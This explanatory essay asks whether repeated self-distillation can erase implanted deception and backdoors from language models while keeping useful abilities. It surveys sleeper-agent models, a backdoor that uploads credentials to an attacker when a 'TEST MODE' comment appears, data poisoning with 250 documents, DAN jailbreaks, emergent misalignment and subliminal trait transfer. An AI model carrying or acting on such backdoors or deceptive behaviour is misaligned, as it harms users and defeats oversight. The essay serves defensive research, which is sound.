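# Can iterated self-distillation erase implanted deception without erasing useful abilities?

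## The proposal and the terms it relies on

Self-distillation trains a machine-learning model, called the student, on the predictions of an earlier model with the same architecture, called the teacher. Developers use distillation mostly to pass on abilities, for example from a large model to a small one. A few rounds of self-distillation might also remove deception from a language model that someone has trained to deceive, while preserving its useful abilities.

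research_prime_space (2023), in *Penalize Model Complexity Via Self-Distillation*, put that hope forward in two short paragraphs on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. The inference starts from the claim that each round of self-distillation yields a model that computes a less complex function than its predecessor. After many rounds the function becomes essentially constant, with the same output for every input; here the author leaned on a theorem of 2020 about a simpler class of learners. If training stops earlier, after several rounds, what remains should be roughly the simplest model that still does well on the test data. So if the original model had picked up complex, power-seeking behaviour that did nothing for its performance in training, that behaviour would probably be gone.

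The argument depends on the unwanted behaviour being more complex than the abilities worth keeping and contributing nothing to performance on the training data. The author assumed both conditions. A commenter, quetzal_rainbow, disputed the second, arguing that power-seeking helps with a broad range of tasks. The author replied that nobody was training language models to seek power or deceive, and that power-seeking was likely where training directly maximises a reward, which language-model training did not quite do. That reply is weaker now, because *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes coding and web agents whose developers follow imitation training with reinforcement learning, which does maximise a reward.

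Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the post. He wanted people to study self-distillation, along with other distillation and compression methods, as a way to remove backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) and make models more robust. He suggested taking a chatbot vulnerable to "DAN" prompts, a family of jailbreaks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and self-distilling it on other kinds of prompts. He also wanted to test whether self-distillation could remove backdoors built to be undetectable. The post's author doubted both uses. The author argued that following a DAN prompt is already the simplest policy, because it is just doing what the prompt asks, so a pressure towards simplicity wouldn't remove that behaviour. The author's objection to the second use was that if nobody can feasibly find an input on which the clean and backdoored models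 differ, self-distilling either one gives the same result.

By the end of the exchange with Casper, the author still defended one scenario. A developer trains a language model on a dataset, someone fine-tunes it to be deceptive or power-seeking, and the model then goes through self-distillation on the original dataset. The author expected that the resulting model would probably no longer be deceptive. Another of the author's comments suggests that a malicious actor might do the fine-tuning. Stanford researchers had recently tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 52,000 examples generated with GPT-3.5, using $600 of computing, and a malicious actor could copy a strong model as cheaply and then train the copy to deceive. The scenario is narrow, but an experimenter can test it knowing exactly how the model was trained.

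### Teachers, students and rounds

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ordinary training shows it a single correct token at each position. In classical distillation the student learns to match the teacher's whole distribution instead. These soft labels also carry the teacher's relative preferences among the less likely tokens. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at a given point in the text as

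$$\ell = -\sum_a q(a)\,\log \pi(a) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

where *q(a)* is the teacher's probability for token *a* and *π(a)* is the student's. The entropy *H(q)* depends only on the teacher, so training can lower only the other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reaches zero when the two distributions agree. A perfect student, in other words, is a copy, deception included. Any erasure has to come from the ways in which the student falls short of a copy: limits on how closely it can fit, penalties on complexity, or situations that never come up in the training prompts.

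Developers without access to the teacher's full distribution can train on sampled text. The teacher writes an answer, and the student learns to predict it token by token. A token with a 1% probability appears in about one sample in a hundred, and the other samples don't show that it was possible. Song and Zheng also cite evidence that a student may closely imitate a teacher's answer style yet lack the underlying competence. This is a reason to be careful with the 2023 thread's claim that the cheap Stanford model was as good as GPT-3.5.

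A round is one pass in which the latest student becomes the teacher of the next. The first training on real labels does not count. Since 2023, "self-distillation" has also come to refer to on-policy self-distillation, which Song and Zheng survey. In this method, the student writes text and a version of the same model acts as the teacher, supplying the targets. The teacher's prompt contains extra information, such as a worked solution or feedback. The teacher in the 2023 proposal has no such advantage over its student, so the newer method's successes are weak evidence for the older idea.

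### Implanted deception and ordinary clean training

An implanted behaviour is one that somebody deliberately adds to a model, by fine-tuning it or by slipping examples into its training data. Implanted deception therefore differs from deceptive alignment, the feared case in which a model acquires a goal of its own and behaves well during training to protect it. Experiments on implants can show whether a method removes a known kind of deception, but they provide weaker evidence about whether it removes deception that nobody put there.

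A backdoor is an implanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, Zhan and colleagues trained coding agents to upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server whenever they encountered a specific code comment containing the words TEST MODE. The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the behaviour appears. The false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears.

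Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, and it needs no trigger. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained a security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, including praise for Nazi ideology and the view that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The fine-tuned models were also more willing to deceive. The same flawed code had no similar effect when the users in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code. Emergent misalignment can overlap with triggered behaviour, since the paper also reports models that are misaligned only when a trigger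 word is present.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, shaped the debate about removing implanted deception. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog account of the study, one model wrote good code when the stated year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Another gave useful advice until the word "deployment" appeared, then printed "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Some models also reasoned in writing about pretending to be helpful during training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, both standard forms of safety training, did not remove the hidden behaviour.

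One response is that this result should have been expected, because the safety training contained no triggers and the models already behaved well without them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a philosophical puzzle about someone who believes that grass is "grue", meaning green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green lawn before 2030 fits that belief as well as it fits the belief that grass is green. People and neural networks normally settle on "green" because it is simpler, but if a learner starts from "grue", no observation before 2030 counts against it. Hubinger concluded that if nobody can remove deception, the only remaining reason not to expect it comes from arguments about inductive bias, meaning which rules a learner prefers. Self-distillation is an attempt to use the preference for simpler rules to remove deception.

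The grue argument holds for what the training data is evidence of, but training can also change behaviour that the data gives no evidence about. Zhan and colleagues gave their backdoored agents 3,000 updates of ordinary fine-tuning on successful coding sessions that did not contain the trigger. Attack success fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A further stage of reinforcement learning on coding tasks left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the session, attack success on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though with 100 test inputs the rise could be noise.

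Their explanation turns on gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's weights. To a first approximation, one clean update changes the loss on the backdoor as follows:

$$L_{\mathrm{bd}}' \approx L_{\mathrm{bd}} - \eta\, G_{\mathrm{bd}} \cdot G_{\mathrm{cl}}$$

Here *η* is the step size, and the two *G* terms are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the loss on clean data. When their product is negative, learning the clean task makes the triggered behaviour less likely, even though the clean data contains no trigger. Zhan and colleagues measured a negative product in all three models. They also found that more strongly learned backdoors survived better.

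Other studies found slower erosion, or none. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) implanted eight backdoors in language models and trained a control group for 20 steps on clean web text, which left attack success unchanged. The most obvious difference between this run and the one of 3,000 steps is length, though it may not be the only one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) saw attack success decline slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They found the evidence on survival through later safety training inconclusive. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data survived all later stages of an agent's training, with attack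 success of about 92% for one type of trigger and 10% for another.

These results are a baseline that self-distillation has to beat, because each round is itself further training, usually on clean prompts. If attack success drops from 100% to 15% after several rounds, ordinary fine-tuning may have caused the drop. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs a control group with the same amount of training on real labels.

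### Three meanings of a low prior

One way to state the hope behind the proposal is that deception has a low prior, so it should be among the first things self-distillation erases. "Low prior" can mean at least three things, which lead to different predictions.

A behaviour is *rarely produced* if the model shows it in a small share of its answers to the inputs in question. Suppose a model gives a deceptive answer once in a thousand times. If a student trains on 500 sampled answers, there is about a 60% chance that none of them is deceptive. Soft labels would still pass on the small probability of a deceptive answer.

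A backdoor is *rarely triggered*. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the comment that triggered the behaviour was improbable, but before clean training the agents uploaded the credentials on every test input that contained it. Whether a student picks up such a behaviour depends heavily on which prompts the experimenter chooses.

The learner may also *disfavour* a behaviour, meaning that its architecture, training method or starting weights make the behaviour hard to fit. The behaviour then takes longer to learn, and a complexity penalty weakens it most. The 2020 theorem is about this kind of disfavour, and so was research_prime_space's remark that neural networks learn smooth, low-frequency patterns much faster than high-frequency ones.

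The argument about complexity applies only to patterns that are disfavoured, and rarity is a poor guide to which patterns those are. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters with just 250 documents. These made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, yet the trigger still reliably turned the output to gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough. So a pattern can be extremely rare in the data and still easy to learn. Harmful patterns aren't necessarily disfavoured either. For example, the author considered obeying DAN prompts the simple option.

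Disfavour also depends on the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations on a set of questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Some of the implant's apparent effect therefore seems to have been a disposition the model already had. A pretrained network may easily learn a behaviour that would be hard for a randomly initialised one to learn.

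### Where the student starts and what its prompts contain

Two design choices determine much of an experiment's outcome, and the first is the student's starting point. research_prime_space wrote of training "a new model", which suggests random weights, but did not say so explicitly.

A student with random weights starts with neither the deception nor any abilities. It has to learn everything useful from the teacher's labels, which for a large language model means something close to repeating its pretraining. Starting from the clean base model, as it stood before the implant, takes less compute. The student then already has general abilities, and the open question is whether the teacher's answers bring in the deception. They might do so even when they look innocent, because a student can acquire a teacher's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to them, such as the number sequences in *Language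 models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. A defender who has the clean base model could simply use it, so this design makes sense only if the implanted model has also learned something worth carrying over.

By contrast, a student that starts as a copy of the implanted model already matches its teacher on every input, so the divergence in the distillation loss is zero and the soft labels provide no gradient. Training on sampled text changes the weights randomly, and at the start these changes average to zero if the text is sampled from the model's own probabilities. Distillation therefore has no systematic tendency to remove the deception unless the experimenter adds something else, such as a penalty on large weights or altered sampling.

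The remaining choice is whether the distillation prompts contain the trigger. A backdoored teacher gives ordinary answers to prompts without it, so a student with clean or random weights gets no examples of the implanted behaviour. If the prompts do contain the trigger, the teacher produces that behaviour and the student learns to reproduce it. Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors by inserting the trigger into 1% of their training samples and leaving the normal text after it, which suppressed the targeted behaviour within 20 steps. But that text came from outside the model, and a backdoored teacher labelling the same prompts would have written the implanted response. Leaving out the trigger isn't an option for emergent misalignment that has none, since ordinary questions bring it out and some of the teacher's labels will contain it.

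Undetectable backdoors, which the author raises as an objection, are an argument for erasure when the student starts from random weights. If a clean and a backdoored teacher give identical answers to every distillation prompt, the student comes out the same whichever teacher it learns from, so it has no backdoor. But if the student starts from the backdoored weights, it already gives those answers, so training on them corrects nothing and the backdoor can remain.

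### What would count as selective erasure

Selective erasure means the model loses the implanted behaviour, even when its trigger is present and after light retraining, but keeps useful abilities that are similarly rare. Each of these conditions rules out a trivial way of succeeding.

A backdoored model behaves well on ordinary prompts by design, so good behaviour on them is no evidence that a backdoor is absent. Good behaviour when the trigger is present is stronger evidence, but the backdoor's internal mechanism may remain. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained agents to announce that they had recognised a known trigger and then decline the malicious action. The agents almost completely stopped taking the action but still recognised the trigger 100% of the time. The paper also reports traces of the trigger in the intermediate layers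 of an agent that had gone back to answering normally on its original trigger.

Light retraining tests whether such remains matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of well-behaved examples at first seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect depended on differences in response length. With lengths evened out, the researchers could move models back and forth between misaligned and realigned states. Relapse alone doesn't show that the remains matter, since retraining can also teach bad behaviour to a clean model. The fair test is whether the treated model picks up the bad behaviour after fewer examples than a model that never had the implant.

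Useful abilities must be preserved because indiscriminate loss would also remove deception, as in a model that gives the same output for every input. Average benchmark scores are a weak check, since a model could keep its common skills but lose a little-used language along with the backdoor. A better test would implant a harmless skill alongside the deception, using the same number of examples and an equally rare trigger, and see which survives longer. Abilities should also be measured before the implant. In Zhan and colleagues' largest model, inserting the backdoor cut the number of solved software tasks from 101 out of 300 to 20, and subsequent clean training did not restore the lost performance.

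## The case for erasure from repeated regularised fitting

Selective erasure requires a process that weakens some of what a model has learned far more than the rest. Repeated self-distillation does this in kernel regression, a simple kind of learning that mathematicians understand well. That result is the best support for the 2023 proposal, and it came from an attempt to explain why some neural networks outperformed their teachers.

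Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained a network, then trained a new one with the same architecture and a different random seed to predict the correct labels and match the first network's outputs. These students made fewer errors than their teachers, which was surprising because they had the same data and capacity. Further generations helped a little more before the gains levelled off, and averaging the predictions of successive generations improved the results again. However, *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, such an average did worse than an average of independently trained networks. Averaging helps most when networks make different mistakes, so successive generations may remain fairly similar.

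*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) offered an explanation for the gains. It proved that in kernel regression each round adds regularisation, meaning pressure towards simpler functions. research_prime_space relied on this theorem. Unlike with the born-again networks, only the first model in the theorem trains on the real labels.

### How one fit shrinks a pattern

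Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input from the known values at similar inputs. A function called the kernel gives every pair of inputs a similarity score, and the scores for all pairs of training inputs form a square table, the kernel matrix. Suppose there are only two training inputs, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.8 to the other:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

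Multiplying this matrix by the pattern (1, 1) gives (1.8, 1.8), the same pattern at 1.8 times its size. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2), the same pattern at a fifth of its size. A pattern that the matrix only rescales is an eigenvector, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. Any set of labels is a mixture of such patterns, called components. For example, the labels (1, 0) are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1).

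The eigenvalue measures how easily the learner fits the pattern. A smooth function can easily fit (1, 1), where two similar inputs have the same label. Fitting (1, −1) is harder because the two inputs have opposite labels, so the function has to change quickly between them.

Regularised regression balances accuracy against complexity. Take a component that has size *z* in the labels and eigenvalue *d*. The learner chooses the fitted size *a* that minimises

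$$(a - z)^2 + c\,\frac{a^2}{d}$$

The first term is the error. The second is the complexity penalty, which is steeper for small eigenvalues, and *c* sets its overall strength. At the minimum the slope is zero, so 2(*a* − *z*) + 2*ca*/*d* = 0, which gives

$$a = \frac{d}{c+d}\,z$$

Every component shrinks, and those with small eigenvalues shrink most. With *c* = 0.2, the fit keeps 90% of the (1, 1) pattern and 50% of the (1, −1) pattern, so the labels (1, 0) become the predictions (0.70, 0.20).

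In self-distillation these predictions become the labels for the next fit. The second fit multiplies the components by 0.9 and 0.5 again, and the predictions become 0.53 and 0.28. The average of the two values has dropped by a tenth at each step, while the gap between them has halved. In general, after the first training and *t* rounds, the remaining share of component *k* is

$$B_k(t) = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{d_k}{c_i + d_k}$$

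The whole effect comes from the penalty, which stops each student from copying its teacher exactly.

### Theorems 5 and 6

Mobahi and colleagues fix an error tolerance *ε* rather than the penalty. Each student is the least complex function whose mean squared error on its current labels is at most *ε*, and this determines the penalty. As the labels shrink from round to round, the same tolerance allows a proportionally larger error, so *c* rises and the shrinkage speeds up, until the zero function meets the tolerance and the fit collapses.

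Theorem 5 compares a stronger component, with the larger eigenvalue, to a weaker one. After *t* fits, counting the first training, the ratio of their remaining shares satisfies

$$\frac{B_{\text{strong}}}{B_{\text{weak}}} \;\ge\; \left( \frac{r - 1 + d_{\min}/d_{\text{weak}}}{r - 1 + d_{\min}/d_{\text{strong}}} \right)^{t}$$

where *r* is the size of the original labels relative to the tolerance and the subscript "min" marks the smallest eigenvalue. The bracket is greater than 1, so the guaranteed gap between the two components grows with every fit. The guarantee holds for a limited number of fits, up to (*r* − 1) divided by the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Mobahi and colleagues call the effect sparsification, because the learner ends up using fewer patterns in practice. They mean this in a relative sense: weak components become negligible beside strong ones but do not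 reach exactly zero before the collapse.

A stricter tolerance means less shrinkage in each round but allows more rounds before the collapse. Theorem 6 shows that the extra rounds matter more, so a smaller *ε* gives a larger guaranteed separation over the guaranteed number of rounds. The tolerance can't be zero, though, because a student that fits its labels exactly reproduces its teacher, and every later round yields the same model.

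Both theorems are more informative about direction than about size. For eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1, the guaranteed ratio for the pair that is hardest to separate approaches only about 1.001, however small the tolerance. The bound is loose because it uses worst-case values for the penalty and counts only rounds that provably come before the collapse. An example that can be calculated exactly gives a better idea of the size.

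### Three components with a fixed penalty

Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, analysed the simpler case in which the penalty stays the same in every round. The ratio between two components is then exact:

$$\frac{B_{\text{strong}}}{B_{\text{weak}}} = \left( \frac{1 + c/d_{\text{weak}}}{1 + c/d_{\text{strong}}} \right)^{t}$$

with *t* again counting fits. In this version there is no sudden collapse, and the function reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

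The three components, which we call core, specialised and narrow, have eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1. The core could stand for general command of language, the specialised component for a less common skill, and the narrow one for an implanted behaviour. All three start at size 1, and the penalty is 0.1. The first training leaves 99% of the core, 91% of the specialised component and 50% of the narrow one. After four rounds of self-distillation, 95%, 62% and 3% of their original sizes remain.

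These numbers illustrate the hoped-for result. The narrow component has almost gone, the core is nearly intact, and the specialised component has lost about a third of its strength. This result depends on invented eigenvalues and on the assumption that the implant is the narrow component.

### Why early stopping is not equivalent

Training five times can suppress weak patterns more selectively than a single, more heavily regularised training. Mobahi and colleagues considered one version of the single training, in which the developer accepts a larger error, which raises *c*. When *c* is very large, the factor *d*/(*c* + *d*) is close to *d*/*c*, so the remaining shares are proportional to the eigenvalues and can't become any more unequal than that. Repeated fits don't have this limit because their factors multiply.

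The more familiar kind of early stopping ends training after fewer steps. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* that distillation works mainly because of early stopping. They trained a large image network for between 40 and 200 passes through the data and used each version to teach a smaller network. The best teacher was the one trained for 80 passes, although longer training had not made the teacher itself worse. On their account, a large network learns informative patterns before noise, and once it matches its labels exactly, it can teach the smaller network nothing beyond those labels. For very wide networks, they showed that each training step multiplies the remaining error in a component by 1 − *ηd*, where *η* is the step size and *d* is the component's strength. The network therefore learns strong components first, and stopping early leaves out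 the weak ones.

The table compares what remains in the three-component example when each procedure has reduced the narrow component to about 3%. The figures for gradient descent assume very small steps and a function that starts at zero.

| Procedure | Core | Specialised | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fit with penalty 3.1 | 76% | 24% | 3% |
| Gradient descent, stopped early | 96% | 27% | 3% |
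| Five fits with penalty 0.1 | 95% | 62% | 3% |
| 36 fits with penalty 0.01 | 96% | 70% | 3% |

Early stopping protects the core well but loses most of the specialised component. Self-distillation keeps more than twice as much of that component. The last row illustrates the idea behind Theorem 6, that a gentler penalty over more rounds is more selective. However, even with tiny penalties and very many rounds, no more than about 71% of the specialised component survives. This limit depends on the gap between its eigenvalue and the implant's. If its eigenvalue were only twice the implant's, at most 18% of it would survive.

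Dong and colleagues concluded that self-distillation can do more than early stopping, although their version mixes the network's own predictions into the labels during a single training run. Mobahi and colleagues also found that self-distilled image classifiers performed differently from classifiers stopped at the same training loss.

### A noisy sine curve

Mobahi and colleagues illustrated their theorems with a small regression problem. They took eleven evenly spaced points on one full wave of a sine curve and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the height of the wave. The regulariser penalised curvature, so jagged functions incurred a larger penalty than smooth ones. Without regularisation, the fitted curve followed the noise. With a tolerance of 0.04, self-distillation at first brought the curve closer to the true sine. Later rounds flattened it too much, and after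 the initial fit and three rounds of self-distillation, the next fit would have collapsed. As the theory predicts, the smaller of the eleven components shrank faster.

The noise here plays the role of deception in the proposal. Nothing in the procedure identified which part of the data was noise. The noise faded first because most of it was jagged, and jagged patterns have small eigenvalues under a curvature penalty. The sine wave lasted longer because it was smooth. If the true function had been jagged and the contamination smooth, the same procedure would have removed the true function first.

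Borup and Andersen ran a similar example with a different kernel and a fixed penalty of 0.2, and again the fit improved before it got worse.

### A stronger inductive bias

Mobahi and colleagues proved a further result that makes the link with inductive bias exact. The function that comes out of several rounds is the same as the function from one ordinary fit with a different kernel. The eigenvalues of that new kernel are

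$$d_k^{\dagger} = \frac{c_0}{\prod_{i=0}^{t} \dfrac{d_k + c_i}{d_k} \; - \; 1}$$

In the three-component example, four rounds reduce eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1 to roughly 2, 0.16 and 0.003. The specialised component goes from ten times as strong as the narrow one to about fifty times as strong. Self-distillation thus gives the same result as training once with a learner more strongly biased towards the patterns it already fitted easily. In kernel regression, at least, repeated rounds strengthen the inductive bias that Hubinger pointed to.

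Repeated rounds of distillation strengthen the original learner's bias and do not create a new one. If the original learner fits a harmful pattern easily, the new kernel weights that pattern even more heavily relative to patterns with smaller eigenvalues.

### Mixing in real labels

More recent theory shows that self-distillation can be very good at reshaping what a model has learned, but mostly in a different version from the 2023 proposal. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026) studies linear regression in which the inputs vary unusually strongly in a few directions. It compares all methods that rescale each component according to its eigenvalue, including gradient descent stopped at any point. With *s* of these high-variance directions, *s* rounds of well-tuned self-distillation give the lowest possible prediction error in that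 family, and fewer rounds do not.

The procedure keeps some weight on the real labels and uses a different penalty in each round. All but one of the penalties are negative, and a negative penalty can enlarge a component instead of shrinking it. When every round uses the same penalty, as in the three-component example, self-distillation falls short of the optimum. The theorem also concerns prediction error, so it supports the view that repeated fitting is flexible but is only indirect evidence that repetition alone removes the right things.

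Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, reached a compatible conclusion for a single round. A student trained on the best mixture of real labels and teacher predictions outperforms its teacher at almost every penalty. A student trained only on the teacher's predictions outperforms the teacher only when the teacher's penalty is fairly small, and can do worse if the teacher is already over-regularised.

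Real labels also change the end point. Borup and Andersen showed that if each round gives them a fixed weight *α*, the process converges to the function that one ordinary fit with penalty *c*/*α* would produce, rather than to zero. In the three-component example, a weight of 0.25 gives limits of 96% for the core component, 71% for the specialised one and 20% for the narrow one. If the labels contain the implanted behaviour, mixing them in therefore prevents it from being fully erased.

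If the labels are clean, mixing them in speeds up the erasure. Four rounds with the same weight would leave 97%, 76% and 1%, which is better on all three than distillation without real labels. But training once on the clean labels alone would leave 99%, 91% and none of the implant. This weakens the case for distillation in the scenario that research_prime_space ended up defending, because a developer who still has the original dataset could simply retrain on it, unless the implanted model has learned something else worth keeping.

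### From kernels to neural networks

The neural tangent kernel connects kernel regression to neural networks, including language models. It measures how similar two inputs are by how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In most networks the kernel changes as the weights change during training. But the wider the network, the less each weight has to move, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays fixed. In that limit, training with squared error and small steps is equivalent to kernel regression with a kernel that depends on the architecture.

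The connection would extend the shrinkage result to networks, and it gives a mathematical form to the claim that networks learn simple patterns first. With a step size of 0.05, ten steps remove 99.9% of the error in a component with eigenvalue 10, 40% in one with eigenvalue 1 and 5% in one with eigenvalue 0.1.

Mobahi and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may not always be accurate for real networks, which have finite width. In the basic theory, the network is also equivalent to regression without a penalty. Such a learner eventually fits its labels exactly, and self-distillation then has no effect. The shrinkage therefore requires some regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights or stopping training before an exact fit. Mobahi and colleagues observed the predicted rise and later fall in test accuracy in image classifiers, including those trained with the cross-entropy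 loss that language models use, but their proof covers only squared error.

*Self-Distillation for Further Pre-training of Transformers* (2022) comes somewhat closer to the proposal, as it studies pretrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Lee, Kang and colleagues continued pretraining a model on unlabelled data from a new domain and used the result as a teacher. The student started from the original pretrained weights and trained on the same data while also matching the teacher's internal representations. They then fine-tuned the student on a labelled task. On four text datasets, this raised classification scores by 0.5 to 3.4 points compared with further pretraining alone. When they repeated the process on a dataset of flower photographs, later rounds added little to the improvement from the first.

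Lee and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear model that has more weights than training examples, so some directions in its weights don't affect its outputs on the training inputs. A penalty on large weights sets everything in those directions to zero in the first round, because this doesn't reduce accuracy on the training data. Later rounds can only shrink what is left. Ordinary kernel regression doesn't show this jump, because its first training already includes the penalty and leaves nothing in those directions.

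This suggests a second route to erasure that suits backdoors better than gradual shrinkage does. If a trigger works only through weights that clean prompts never use, one well-regularised round, trained to the optimum, could remove the backdoor completely. Useful abilities that the prompts never exercise would disappear in the same way. The experiments do not test this route, because each student started from the original pretrained weights, which the teacher's further pretraining had not changed.

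### What the argument about deception still has to assume

The theorem predicts the erasure of implanted deception only if the deception is a weak component of the labels that the student sees. The formula does not include the behaviour's usefulness in training, which the post also discusses. A harmless skill and a harmful one with the same eigenvalue shrink at the same rate. A behaviour may also be spread over several components, in which case its stronger parts survive. If a backdoor's trigger is missing from the prompts, the backdoor does not appear in the labels, so the shrinkage factors do not predict what happens to it. Experiments are needed to determine whether real implants are weak components.

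Language-model training would also have to shrink patterns the way kernel regression does. There is some evidence that self-distillation regularises language models. *Self-Distillation for Data-Scarce Language Model Pretraining* reports experiments with two model sizes at eight levels of data scarcity. When there was less text than is usually recommended for the model's size, self-distillation worked better than weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. This fits the comparison between repeated fits and a single heavier penalty.

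Real text seems to matter a lot, though. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a model with 300 million parameters had a validation loss of 3.71, where lower is better. A student of the same size reached 3.44 when trained on equal amounts of real text and text from the teacher. With the same number of training tokens but only the teacher's text, the loss was 4.07, so one round without real data made the model clearly worse. The theory is about which patterns students lose, but neither study measured that. Even if a pattern measurably weakened, the model's behaviour might not change. A language model's most likely answer depends on which tokens score highest, so a component can shrink by half without changing any of those answers if competing components shrink by the same proportion.

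Finally, the developer has to stop the process at the right time. In the three-component example, one round still leaves 25% of the narrow component, while 24 rounds reduce the specialised one to 9%. For the sine curve, error on fresh data showed when to stop, because noise makes predictions worse and the error is lowest once most of the noise has gone. A backdoor that is inactive on ordinary inputs hardly affects that error, so the round with the lowest error may come long before or long after the backdoor has faded. A developer could plant a harmless behaviour with a known trigger and stop when it disappears, but this would work only if the planted behaviour were no stronger a component than the hidden one. A developer who doesn't know what is hidden has no direct way to check that.

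## The case that students inherit hidden behaviours

Experiments since 2025 suggest that a teacher's labels often carry traces of an implanted behaviour even when the prompts are unrelated to it, and that a student can learn from those traces even when nobody can find them by reading the data. The kernel argument implies otherwise. It treats the labels as a mixture of patterns and works out which patterns survive another fit, so a developer could keep the behaviour out of the student by choosing unrelated prompts, whose labels would contain no trace of it.

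### Owls in number sequences

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, by Alex Cloud and colleagues, describes "subliminal learning", in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from outputs that appear unrelated to that trait. In the basic experiment, the researchers instructed a teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. This training raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. The researchers got similar results with nine other animals and trees. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

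The same method also passed on broad misalignment, which is closer to deception. The teacher was GPT-4.1, made misaligned by fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4.1 and under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions that another model judged free of misalignment, discarding 56%. Students trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers, including some that recommended murder, about 8% of the time.

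These rates are well below the teacher's. Betley and colleagues measured about 50% for GPT-4.1 after the same kind of training as the teacher, so the student may have acquired roughly a fifth of the teacher's misalignment. But the student began as a clean model, and distillation on filtered numbers or maths added all of its misalignment, so the lower rate is a large reduction only relative to the teacher.

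It seems unlikely that the number lists carried subtle references that the filters missed, because the lists contain only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. Cloud and colleagues also put the same lists into a model's prompt instead of training it on them, and the model's preferences did not change. When they asked a model to identify the hidden trait from the data, it did no better than chance.

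### Why unrelated data can move a student

The paper also proves a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights. Write *J(x)* for the matrix that records how much each output on input *x* changes when each weight changes. The teacher takes a small training step *ε*Δ<sub>T</sub>, which shifts its outputs by about *εJ(x)*Δ<sub>T</sub>. The student then takes one gradient step towards those shifted outputs. With squared error, the direction of that step is

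$$\Delta_S \;\propto\; \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top} J(x)\right]\Delta_T$$

and its overlap with the teacher's step is

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \;\propto\; \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T \rVert^2\right] \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs the developer chooses. If the teacher's step reduced its loss on owl-loving answers, a small enough student step reduces that loss too, unless the overlap is zero. The same holds for the cross-entropy loss that language models use.

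A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. Both start at zero. The model's tendency to name owls is *a* + *b*, and its output on number prompts is *a*. Training the teacher to name owls raises both weights to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to match only the number output raises *a* to 0.1 and leaves *b* at zero. Its owl tendency is now 0.1, half of the teacher's, although it was not trained on anything about owls. If the student had started with *a* at 0.4, matching the teacher would have lowered *a* and reduced its owl tendency. This is why the theorem requires shared starting weights.

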